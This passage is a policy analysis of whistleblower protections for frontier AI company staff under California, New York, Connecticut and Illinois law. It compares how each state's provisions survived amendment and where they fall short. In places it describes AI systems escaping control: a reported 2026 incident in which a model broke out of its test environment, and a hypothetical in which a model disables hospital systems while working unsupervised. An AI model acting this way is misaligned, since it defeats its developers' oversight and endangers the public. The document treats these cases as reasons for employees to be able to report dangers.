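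The deleted section also protected reports of a "risk", which fits test results better than Section 740's "substantial and specific danger". An evaluator usually knows what a model can do but not who will misuse it, or when. New York courts may accept evidence of what a model can do as showing a specific danger, but the RAISE Act's original wording would have made the evaluator's case easier.

People at outside testing firms lost the most from the deletion. Section 740, the general statute, protects someone who reports her own employer's conduct. If she works for an evaluation company and discovers that a client's model is dangerous, the danger comes from the client's conduct, so Section 740 probably does not stop her employer from firing her to keep the contract. The deleted section would have prohibited that firing.

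Finally, Section 740 has no provision on nondisclosure agreements. An employee could argue that suing her over a report would "penalize" her, but she would be making that argument after the company had sued. The deleted section would have prohibited the company from preventing the report, although it did not mention contracts.

Gounardes evidently thought that Section 740 needed improvement, because he co-sponsored the bill to revise it about three weeks after he introduced the RAISE Act. If the sponsors dropped the RAISE Act's employee section because they considered Section 740 sufficient, they were relying on a law that one of them was trying to strengthen. Currently, an employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for reasons other than the employee's report. Under the bill, the employee would only have to show that her report was a motivating factor, although an employer that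 would have taken the same action anyway would owe her less. The bill would also add damages for emotional distress.

### Where a New York evaluator can send a warning

An evaluator in New York has no legal right to an anonymous reporting channel inside her company, and the section deleted from the original bill would not have given her one. She may still have a channel if her employer runs one for its Californian staff and chooses to open it to everyone. Anonymity could matter more than the right to sue to an employee who fears subtle punishment more than dismissal.

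The RAISE Act offers an employee a partial substitute, a way to report outside the company. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must create a way for developers and any "member of the public" to report critical safety incidents. Section 740 would treat this office as a public body, so a report to it could qualify for protection. But, as in SB 53, most of these incidents involve actual harm, so few warnings based on test results would qualify. The office must also review companies' reports, but it "may" review those from the public.

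An employee can write to New York's attorney general, who publicly asked for reports in 2026. But the RAISE Act does not require any official to read an employee's warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone. Nor does it require any official to tell the legislature how many such warnings arrive, as California's attorney general must from 2027.

The new office could narrow this gap, because the RAISE Act allows it to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps require companies to publish how their staff can raise safety concerns. That would at least show which companies have an anonymous channel. The office almost certainly could not give employees a new right to sue, because the act rules out private lawsuits.

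## Did employee protections survive better than other demands, and why?

Employee protections fared better than outside audits and limits on releasing dangerous models, but no better than published safety plans or incident reports. By October 2026 California, New York, Connecticut and Illinois had enacted rules specifically for frontier developers. Three of the four states protect employees, and a different set of three requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. Only Illinois requires audits, and none of the four now bars companies from releasing a model that is too dangerous.

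| Bill or law | Employee protections | Published safety plans | Incident reports | Outside audits | Limits on deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, passed August 2024, vetoed) | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly | Yes |
| SB 53 (California, signed September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Within 15 days | No | No |
| RAISE Act as introduced (New York, March 2025) | Yes | Yes | Within 72 hours | Yearly | Yes |
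| RAISE Act as passed (June 2025, signed in December) | No | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended (March 2026) | No | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | No |
| Public Act 26-15 (Connecticut, signed May 2026) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois, signed July 2026) | Yes | From 2028 | Within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | No |

A limit on deployment here means a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm. This excludes Illinois's rule that large developers must file a statement of who owns them before deploying a model in the state, because that rule doesn't depend on the model's risk.

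New York is an exception to most general claims about which demands survive. Its bill's sponsors removed the employee section and the annual audits in the same revision, but kept the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was one of the strictest demands in SB 1047, and it stayed in New York's bill about nine months longer than the employee section did.

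Confusion about New York's deleted whistleblower section has spread to other states. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, still credits New York with whistleblower protections. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the same mistake in September 2025, citing an earlier version of the New York bill. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, correctly describes New York as having no such protections.

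The four laws also aren't independent tests of whether employee protections survive better than other demands. Davis Wright Tremaine says California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, and Connecticut borrowed California's definitions. Once California had kept its employee section, other states could copy it with little effort.

### Bills that did not pass

Colorado provides the best test of how employee protections fare without other safety rules around them. HB25-1212, introduced in February 2025, contained only employee protections. Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the original text, which protected workers who reported a breach of a public safety law, a substantial risk to public safety that broke no law, or a false statement about such risks. The text required developers to run an anonymous reporting channel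 with monthly updates. It let workers who suffered retaliation sue for reinstatement, the greater of $10,000 or their lost pay, punitive damages and attorney's fees.

A Democrat and a Republican sponsored the bill in the House, and a committee approved it by 7 votes to 3 on 4 March. By then, amendments had narrowed it to roughly the world's ten largest developers, according to The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado* (2025). The House then postponed debate several times, and the bill died on 8 May without a floor vote.

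Governor Jared Polis, the trade group TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce opposed Colorado's whistleblower bill. The Sum & Substance reported that opponents objected less to protecting whistleblowers than to particular provisions and to Colorado acting alone. An official from Polis's administration warned that companies might move staff to states where workplace disagreements could not lead to punitive damages. The head of a business group called the right to sue "a pretty punitive remedy for a bill that's written so broadly".

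Michigan's HB 4668 doesn't show whether the state's legislators prefer employee protections to other demands, because the whole bill has stalled. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced it on 24 June 2025. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety protocols, report on them quarterly and hire an outside auditor, and would also give employees some protection, according to MIRS News' *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when LegiList's *HB 4668* (2026) recorded its referral to a second committee.

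### Connecticut's employee section

Connecticut is the only state where employee protections passed without any of the other four demands. Most of Public Act 26-15 concerns chatbots, hiring software and children's use of social media. Section 2, about five of the act's 74 pages, protects people who work for frontier developers. The official text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), provides the following:

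- Since 1 October 2026, a frontier developer may not have a rule, policy or contract that allows it to punish any employee for using the state's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of suspected violations of law to public bodies.
- Nor may it have one that allows managers to retaliate against a covered employee who reports an issue with reasonable cause to believe that it indicates a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety due to a catastrophic risk.
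- It must tell covered employees about their rights, either through notices in the workplace or through a written notice each year.
- By 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer must have an anonymous channel through which covered employees can report such a danger in good faith. It must give them "reasonable updates", and share reports and updates at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the report does not accuse.
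- The attorney general can sue for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, which goes to the state and not to the employee.

The definitions of a covered employee and a large frontier developer match California's almost exactly. The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower because it leaves out a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Someone whose job is to prevent loss of control is therefore a covered employee, but she can report that danger only if the model might also help build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or commit one of the listed crimes.

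The ban on retaliation is oddly worded. California forbids a developer to have a policy that retaliates, while Connecticut forbids it to have a policy providing that managers *may* retaliate. Few companies would write such a policy down. On a literal reading, a company might not breach Section 2 of Connecticut's act if a manager fired a researcher on his own initiative. Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes the section more broadly, as prohibiting frontier developers from disciplining employees for reporting certain catastrophic risks. A court could well agree, since the section would otherwise achieve very little.

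Section 2 also has no list of people who may receive a report. California lists the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate as proper recipients. Connecticut mentions the same people only as those who must not be allowed to retaliate, which suggests that a drafter rearranged California's sentence. The omission may help employees, because the text does not limit protection to reports made inside the company.

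Section 2 does not expressly give the employee a right to sue. But it preserves any other remedies available in law, and it omits the sentence ruling out private lawsuits found in the act's sections on subscriptions and companion chatbots. She could try to base a claim on that omission, though it would be weak support.

Neither National Law Review (2026) nor Mondaq (2026) lists any other duty that the act imposes on companies because they are frontier developers. Other parts of the act may also apply to these companies. For example, operators of companion chatbots need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users must mark AI-generated images, audio and video. These duties don't depend on how much computing power a company uses for training, and they don't address catastrophic risk.

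The employee section seems to have attracted little attention. A broader AI bill passed Connecticut's Senate in 2025 but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Lamont helped develop its successor, a collection of more targeted rules. When he signed it on 27 May, he, the attorney general and the bill's main author spoke about children, hiring and social media. None of them mentioned frontier developers' employees in the remarks quoted by the National Law Review.

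### Illinois's audits and its employee section

Illinois enacted both audit requirements and employee protections in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Section 20 follows SB 53 nearly word for word. It covers the same employees, uses the same standard of danger, has the same ban on contracts that silence employees, and requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates.

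Illinois's list of recipients is slightly better than California's. A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also receives companies' incident reports. California's list omits the equivalent office. The employee can report a violation of any part of the Illinois act and can use the attorney general's workplace rights hotline.

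Davis Wright Tremaine presents the anonymous channel as an improvement on California's law, but SB 53 already required one with the same monthly updates. Illinois's enforcement is weaker than California's. Its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones cover missing documents, false statements, missed audits, unreported incidents and failures to follow frameworks, but not retaliation, and the act creates no private right to sue. An employee who wants compensation would have to use the state's general whistleblower statute, which already covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public.

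The audit rules are more demanding. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers only the section on safety frameworks and transparency, so nobody has to check whether the anonymous channel works.

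An earlier Illinois proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, also combined annual audits with employee protections. Its definition of an employee included corporate officers, as well as contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the relevant risks. The 2026 definition includes none of these groups. The audits Illinois eventually enacted were about as strong as those in the earlier proposal, but its employee protections covered far fewer people. Because these were separate bills, the comparison doesn't show that anyone gave up contractor protections in exchange for audits.

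### The cost to companies

Employee protections burden companies less than audits or limits on deployment, which could explain why legislators found them easier to keep. An audit requires a company to pay outsiders every year and open its internal records to them, and a limit on deployment can keep a whole product off the market. Under a ban on retaliation, a company that doesn't want to retaliate has to do little beyond providing some notices and an anonymous channel, which OpenAI already had in March 2024.

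California's amendments are consistent with this. The September 2025 changes listed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed audits, which would not have started until 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but only narrowed the employee section.

Yet business groups took the employee section seriously. CalChamber and two technology trade groups devoted one of the five headed objections in their joint letter to it, even though Wiener had already removed contractors from its coverage. They did not claim that the section would be expensive. The letter can't show whether they would have objected more strongly to audits, because the bill no longer required them.

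Cost alone also fails to explain the outcomes in New York and Illinois. New York's original section on employee protections carried only small penalties for companies, yet it was removed while the deployment ban stayed. Illinois's legislators accepted annual audits, which are almost certainly the most expensive duty in any of the four laws.

### A familiar kind of law

Legislators have passed whistleblower laws for decades, and the new ones for AI employees draw heavily on earlier ones. California put its protections in the Labor Code, and Connecticut's and Illinois's refer to those states' general whistleblower statutes. In California, the Assembly Judiciary Committee considered the merits of SB 53's employee section, while the privacy committee concentrated on the rest of the bill. Lawmakers could therefore judge that section partly as employment law, without first settling how dangerous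 AI is.

A familiar employment issue may also attract allies with no special interest in AI. The California Federation of Labor Unions and SEIU California, a large union, supported SB 53. In Colorado, the ACLU and the teachers' union AFT lobbied for HB25-1212, according to FastDemocracy's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The California unions backed an entire bill, though, so their support doesn't show that the employee section won them over. The Colorado bill contained little besides employee protections, and it failed despite its allies' support.

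The same familiarity could also make the protections look redundant, and opponents used this against them. CalChamber and Polis's official both argued that existing law was enough, and Bores thought his own bill added little to it.

Illinois's general whistleblower statute, like New York's, covered reports of danger to the public, but Illinois legislators enacted a special section anyway. This makes redundancy a less convincing explanation for why New York dropped its section, though overlap with existing law may have made the section easier to drop.

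### Scandal and party politics

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements gave advocates of employee protections named people and a simple story, while audits had nothing comparable. But timing counts against the scandal as the main cause. SB 1047 had an employee section before the dispute became public. The Colorado and New York bills both came less than a year after it, and neither produced an employee protection that became law. Jennifer Gibson, who directs Psst, a group that helps technology workers speak out, publicly supported the Colorado bill.

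By 2026 the scandal seems to have had little role in public arguments for these laws. When Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the sponsor of Illinois's law, welcomed its signing, she spoke of preventing a catastrophe and setting expectations for transparency and accountability (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). This is weak evidence, because brief signing statements leave most things out. The scandal may have kept employee protections on advocates' lists without deciding any vote.

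The evidence for bipartisan support is stronger. California's Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 when the bill still dealt mainly with the public computing cluster and protections for employees, including contractors. This is fairly direct evidence that senators of both parties were willing to protect AI employees, though some may have been voting mainly for the cluster.

Republicans also sponsored protections elsewhere. Besides Soper in Colorado and Lightner in Michigan, Doug Fiefia in Utah proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), which combined whistleblower protections with published safety plans. Conservatives who distrust inspectors may find it easier to support employees who come forward on their own. Soper himself wanted workers who notice a vulnerability to tell their managers before it harms the public.

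Cross-party support was not enough in Colorado, however, where the bill never reached a floor vote. Such support also wasn't limited to employee protections. The Illinois law included audits too, and Edly-Allen called it bipartisan. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a vendor's website, reported votes for it of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

### Endorsements from experts and developers

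The working group's support for broader protections probably made California's employee section easier to defend to Newsom, who had commissioned the group. In a letter of support reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic describes SB 53 as consistent with the direction of both the governor and the group.

But California did not follow all of the same experts' advice. The committee acknowledges that the deleted audits had "aligned with the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation". The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its size, yet the final bill raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators seem to have taken the group's advice where it suited their bargain. The group's influence is harder to find outside California. New York's sponsors cut their employee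 section in the same month that the group published its report.

Support from developers better explains why Illinois requires audits. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws. When a company that would have to pay for audits endorses the bill, legislators have less reason to think audits are unworkable. Illinois also set a later start date for audits than for the rest of the act, which gives companies time to prepare.

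In California, Anthropic's letter lists "clear whistleblower protections" as one of five things that SB 53 would provide. This is support for the section from a company that would have to obey it. But the letter describes the dangers that employees could report using the wording of the September text, which came after the cuts. It is therefore evidence that Anthropic was comfortable with the narrowed version, but not of what the company thought of a version that covered contractors.

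New York is harder to judge because nobody has published what developers told the sponsors about the employee section. In Colorado, FastDemocracy lists Amazon's lobbying position as "monitoring" the bill, which is neither support nor opposition. Developers' endorsements appear to help a bill as a whole, but there is little sign that any company defended the employee section in particular.

### Employees in place of inspectors

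A more principled explanation is that employee protections address a weakness in transparency laws. A company can publish a careful safety plan and then ignore it, and outsiders usually can't tell. The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their own frameworks. Employees can see whether they do, so a legislature that doesn't want to pay for inspectors or require auditors can instead protect employees who report violations.

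Some lawmakers saw employee protections as a form of transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the employee section as "another aspect of transparency" and notes that it protects employees who report false statements in companies' frameworks and transparency reports. Two of the five points in Wiener's statement for the committee concern employees. In Illinois, *HB4705*, a rival bill that did not advance, includes a finding that whistleblower protections are one of the "key instruments to increase transparency".

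If this were the main reason the protections survived, states with safety plans but no audits should have kept their protections, since those states need insiders most. California did, but New York, which also has plans and no audits, dropped its protections. Illinois kept its protections even though it has auditors, and Connecticut protects employees even though it requires no safety plan for them to check. The explanation therefore fits only one of the four states.

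The argument partly holds in New York, where the general statute will, from January 2027, protect employees who report that a company broke its framework. But California's Section 1102.5 already protects such reports, which weakens the case that a transparency law needs a special employee section. The special sections add protection for reports of dangers that no framework covers.

The idea is a good reason to want employee protections, and Illinois's combination of protections and audits is sensible. An auditor visits once a year and reads what the company provides, whereas an employee may notice at any time of year that her team has skipped a test. But the enacted laws suggest that most legislatures did not choose between insiders and auditors in this way.

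### Protections cut down to fit

Sceptics can argue that the protections survived because legislators narrowed them until companies had little reason to fight. The change in who is covered supports this argument. SB 1047, the early drafts of SB 53, the original RAISE Act and the earlier Illinois proposal all covered contractors, but none became law in that form. The three employee sections that states enacted all protect reports of danger only when they come from employees responsible for a short list of risks.

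Comparing Colorado with Connecticut strengthens the point. Both states proposed employee protections without safety plans, audits or incident reports. Colorado's bill protected workers who reported any substantial risk to public safety and let them sue for punitive damages, and the governor opposed it. Connecticut's governor helped write the act that contains that state's protections, which cover only a narrow group of workers who report catastrophic dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the act's $1,000 penalty for violating them.

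The two cases differ in other ways, so the size of the remedy may not have been decisive. Connecticut acted after California, so opponents could not object that it would be alone. Unlike Colorado's bill, which was not part of a larger package, Connecticut's employee section took up a few pages of a long and popular act on children's safety, so an opponent would have had to attack the whole act or find time to object to one part.

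The surviving protections have substance, so the sceptical account goes too far if it treats them as empty. SB 53 kept a burden of proof favourable to employees and protection for those who report dangers that break no law. CalChamber and its allies were still attacking the latter in a letter after the cuts, which suggests that they did not consider the remaining text harmless.

California narrowed every demand that survived, not only the employee protections. Of the thirteen changes that the California committee lists, one removed some people from the whistleblower protections. Others reduced penalties, exempted false statements made in good faith and limited the incidents that companies must report. New York's whistleblower section did not survive, even though its remedies were modest.

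Employee protections may have survived better partly because legislators can weaken them by degrees. Legislators can cover fewer people, require a more serious danger before a report is protected, or lower the penalty, and still truthfully tell supporters that the bill protects whistleblowers. A ban on releasing dangerous models is harder to weaken without giving up its purpose. Audits fall in between, since a legislature can postpone them or allow redactions, as Illinois did.

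Copying probably explains much of the rest. Connecticut and Illinois took their definitions from a compromise that California had already negotiated and that Anthropic had publicly supported. New York also copied California, but only the transparency rules. SB 53's employee protections are in a separate place, the Labor Code, so a drafter who worked only from the transparency rules would have left them out without deciding to. Nobody involved has confirmed this, but it would explain why New York adopted so much of California's law in March 2026 without including a section for AI employees.

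## How strong are the protections that were enacted?

Connecticut and Illinois copied their main definitions from SB 53, so most of its weaknesses now affect employees in three states. Whistleblower groups say SB 53 protects too few people and covers too few dangers, while at least one opponent says it makes staff too hard to dismiss. The whistleblower groups have the better case, though some overstate what an employee must prove.

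### The edge of "covered employee"

SB 53 protects reports of dangers that break no law only if a covered employee makes them, and it defines covered employees by what they are "responsible" for. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are likely to qualify. A court may eventually agree, but for now each company decides whom to notify. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises in-house lawyers to identify their companies' covered employees. If a company leaves an engineer off its list, he keeps any rights he has, because the statute determines who qualifies. But he won't receive the notice and may reasonably assume the law doesn't apply to him.

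A short list of covered employees also makes the internal channel less anonymous, because fewer people could have sent a given report. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify the sender.

LawAI sees one advantage in the limit on job duties, because the staff responsible for these risks are best placed to judge them. That is true, but SB 53 already requires reasonable cause to believe that a danger exists. An employee who misunderstands what he has seen will often fail that test whatever his job is, so the limit matters only to people who would have passed it. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, written about an early draft with a much broader definition, estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people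 would be in a position to report such risks. At that scale, the broader definition would probably not have overwhelmed the attorney general with reports.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, who, according to the San Francisco Public Press, often outnumber employees in the AI industry. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch are most concerned about outside organisations that evaluate models. These evaluators have less reason than the developer to play down a bad result, but a developer can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them from warning the developer's board, a regulator or the public. LawAI adds that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation for helping a government investigation.

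Contractors might carry secrets between rival companies, but that is a better reason for officials to handle reports carefully than to exclude contractors from protection. Developers choose their evaluators, so an evaluation firm that insists on a right to report may lose the work to one that doesn't. This weakens the possible argument for exclusion that a firm, unlike a single employee, can negotiate that right before it signs a contract.

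The Public Press compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which cover contractors and any safety hazard. California's health care law protects even patients who report suspected unsafe care. The Public Press wrongly treats SB 53 as protecting nobody before harm occurs, but SB 53 does cover fewer people and fewer dangers. Older industries have regulators and detailed safety standards, which may explain why legislators wanted a narrower range of dangers for AI. That doesn't explain why they excluded contractors, whose reports would be no harder for the attorney general to assess than those of employees.

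### More than fifty people, in one incident

LawAI calls the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries unprecedented and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem to be too small to report. New York's general statute covers serious harm to a single person. LawAI worries most that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how large a disaster would be before it happens. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage would follow.

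Rosenberg overstates the burden on the employee, who needs reasonable cause to believe that there is a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale but doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen. An evaluator who finds that a model can help someone release a pathogen won't normally have to estimate the number of victims, because an outbreak could plausibly affect far more than 50 people.

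The threshold matters more for smaller but still serious dangers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative raised the case of an employee who reasonably expected $500 million in damage. SB 53 wouldn't protect her report of that danger unless she also thought more than 50 people were at risk. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the "right to warn" letter, welcomed the law but made the same criticism.

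An incident in July 2026 shows how much the threshold can exclude. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the escape would fit one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the employee would also have needed reason to believe that an escape could injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that it endangered public health or safety. A likely break-in at one software company would probably not be enough, unless the employee had evidence that the same model could cause much greater harm elsewhere.

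LawAI also criticises the requirement that the harm arise from a "single incident". A model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate failures at different times, none of them large enough to count. This is a real gap, but the deaths need only *arise from* one incident, and they needn't all happen on one day or in one place. If a model escaped its developer's control and then disabled equipment at several hospitals over a few months, an employee could argue that the escape was the incident. That argument would be harder to make if the model had never escaped and each hospital had suffered a separate fault.

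### Attacks that a person directs

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk treats misuse of a model differently depending on the type of harm. Expert help with a biological weapon can count even if a person asked the model for it, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or supervision. LawAI concludes that the definition excludes a cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs, whatever its scale.

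That may go slightly too far, because someone can direct an attack without supervising it. A criminal could give a model one instruction, leave it running overnight and return to find a hospital network disabled. He arguably didn't supervise that attack. Hackers who approved each step would plainly be supervising theirs, even if the model let them do in a day what would once have taken months. So an employee who foresaw the hackers' attack couldn't rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger.

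Excluding attacks that need a little human supervision is hard to defend for AI models, since these attacks can do as much damage as ones that need none. Legislators may have wanted to exclude ordinary software that criminals happen to use. An employee's best alternative is to look for a violation. If her company's framework promised safeguards against this kind of misuse and managers removed them, she can report that, no matter who would have directed the attack.

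SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Sophie Luskin, writing for Tech Policy Press, objects that lawful government activity can still be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The exclusion should be narrower in practice than it sounds, because it covers risks that come from the government's own activity. An employee who found a dangerous fault during training could still report it even if the Pentagon was a customer. Staff on federal contracts may also have rights under the older federal contractor statute.

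### An honest belief and a reasonable one

Under SB 53, employees need only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who advised several of the letter's signatories without charge, would have preferred a good faith standard throughout. He thinks technical employees could rely on it more easily because they wouldn't have to think like lawyers or risk analysts before speaking.

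Lawyers can confuse the two standards too. *California Enacts New AI Safety and Transparency Laws*, a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings, says SB 53 protects employees who report a "good-faith belief" in a danger or violation. An employee who relied on that description might report a suspicion she couldn't support, lose her job and have no claim under the act.

There is a decent case for the stricter standard. California has long used it in Section 1102.5, and LawAI considers it friendly to whistleblowers. For an evaluator who has test results, the two standards will nearly always lead to the same outcome. They differ for an employee who heard about an alarming result but never saw the data. It seems reasonable to expect her to find out more before writing to the attorney general.

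It is less reasonable to expect this of an employee before she uses her company's internal reporting channel. The channel exists so that the company can hear concerns early, and an unfounded report there does little harm. The legislature could have closed most of the gap by protecting anyone who uses the channel in good faith.

SB 53 may have another gap. LawAI says the law "clearly prohibits" retaliation against people entitled to use the anonymous reporting channel, but Section 1107.1 protects internal reports only if they go to a superior or to a covered employee who can investigate. A company might send reports to its legal department or an outside firm, whose staff may be neither. A court would probably not find that the legislature had required a channel but left its users unprotected. Until a court decides, an employee would be safer if she also told her manager, but she would lose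 her anonymity.

### Do private lawsuits make up for a $10,000 penalty?

LawAI thinks SB 53's $10,000 penalty for retaliation won't deter a large frontier developer, because a company at the law's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten minutes. The same company could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, but only $10,000 for dismissing the employee who revealed the failure. Connecticut's penalty for retaliation is $1,000.

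LawAI expects lawsuits by employees to deter companies more than the penalty does. That is probably right when the employee has reported a violation, since she can seek damages under Section 1102.5. For a senior researcher, lost pay and shares could be worth hundreds of times the penalty. The Mondaq article warns in-house lawyers that such cases can be costly and advises them to review their insurance against employment claims. Lawsuits would deter a company less if its insurer paid.

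Private suits make up for much less when the employee has reported only a danger that breaks no law. Her right to damages is uncertain, so the company may risk little more than an injunction and her attorney's fees. Luskin criticises SB 53 for not explicitly providing back pay and compensatory or punitive damages, as many whistleblower laws do. The criticism is fair, because one sentence listing the available remedies would have spared the first employee to sue an expensive dispute over what she could recover.

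Luskin also points out that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, under which an employee takes her claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. An arbitrator can apply the same law, but her colleagues may never learn that she won. California couldn't easily have banned these agreements, because federal law generally requires courts to enforce them.

Section 1107.2 affects only what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. It doesn't limit what a dismissed employee can claim for her own shares. The Public Press therefore seems to misread SB 53 when it reports that the law stops a whistleblower from suing to recover the loss if a company's share price falls after a disclosure.

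Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, argues instead that the protections are too strong, and calls the section a "layoff shield". It argues that an employee facing dismissal could claim to be a whistleblower, obtain an injunction on very little evidence and keep her job for months, because an appeal wouldn't suspend the injunction. The company might then pay her to settle a weak claim.

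The standard for an injunction is low, but the employee must still show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section, for example by punishing her for a protected report. Vague fears about a model wouldn't be enough. LawAI also notes that the Labor Code already offers the same relief to any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation of law. If the rule shielded employees from layoffs, employers across California should have seen this already, and the post gives no example.

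The same author warns that quarterly reports to directors will create documents that opposing lawyers can use, for instance in a suit claiming that the board ignored a danger. Companies might respond by treating the reports as a formality. This could well happen, and a director who expects a lawsuit may choose her words carefully. But directors who know that a record exists also have a stronger reason to deal with an employee's warning, and giving them that reason is much of the value of the reports.

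### What the attorney general can do with a warning

Ganz and Koch argue more broadly that SB 53 puts too much of the burden on employees. A large developer that discovers a new danger in a model a month after releasing it generally doesn't have to tell the state until somebody has been harmed. An employee can tell the state sooner, but risks her career by doing so.

An employee who reports a dangerous but lawful model has little assurance that anyone will act. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general's hotline doesn't help much. The California Senate Judiciary Committee describes it as a service for people with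 information about possible violations of law, and the office normally refers calls to the responsible authority, which may not exist for a model that is dangerous but lawful.

The attorney general can still pass the report to other officials and check whether the danger reveals a violation. A report about a dangerous release by a large developer may well show that the developer broke a promise in its framework, and the attorney general could then sue. But smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, and SB 53's penalty doesn't apply to them, so a warning about one of them might lead only to correspondence between officials.

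Ganz and Koch suggest that the Office of Emergency Services could shift the burden back to companies because, they say, SB 53 lets the office specify the details of required assessments. That reading is doubtful. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), tells the office to set up ways of receiving reports and allows it to accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, but doesn't expressly let it decide what a company's assessment must contain.

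Their argument about expertise is more convincing. They cite a survey of frontier company employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded the group that ran the survey, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the exact result deserves caution. But an employee who thinks nobody will understand her report has little reason to risk making it, even with strong legal protection.

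Ganz and Koch report that the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI. One of the paper's co-authors now works at the Office of Emergency Services. That should help the state with incident reports, but covered employees' warnings go to the attorney general.

Ganz and Koch add that American insiders who can't find an expert audience at home may turn to the European Union's AI Office, which has opened its own whistleblowing channel. A Californian would be wise to get legal advice first, because the AI Office is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority, so Section 1107.1 wouldn't protect a report to it about a danger that breaks no law.

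### Five people who know about one test

Suppose a large frontier developer in California is about to release a new model. During a test on a simulated network, the model repeatedly shuts down a hospital's systems while working unsupervised on an unrelated task. The company's framework doesn't forbid the release, and managers decide to go ahead. Five people know about the test, and the company punishes each of them for speaking up.

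The safety evaluator who ran the test told her manager and then wrote to the attorney general. Section 1107.1 protects both reports, and the company can't use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them. The section wouldn't have protected her if she had written only to the Office of Emergency Services, or to a colleague with no authority to investigate. In court, the main question would be whether a simulation gave her reasonable cause to believe that the release endangered more than 50 people. The company might argue that real hospitals have backup systems and that real customers supervise the model. She could answer that the model caused the shutdowns when nobody was supervising it. If she won, the court might have to decide whether she could recover damages.

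A product engineer who builds the software customers use to access the model saw the results in a shared document and wrote to the attorney general about the danger. Whether Section 1107.1 protects him depends on his duties. He has a good argument if he maintains the monitoring that should stop a runaway task, but a poor one if he designs menus. He would have been safer reporting a violation, because Section 1102.5 would then protect him whatever his job. If the company's published report implied that its tests had found no such behaviour, he could have reported that as a misleading statement.

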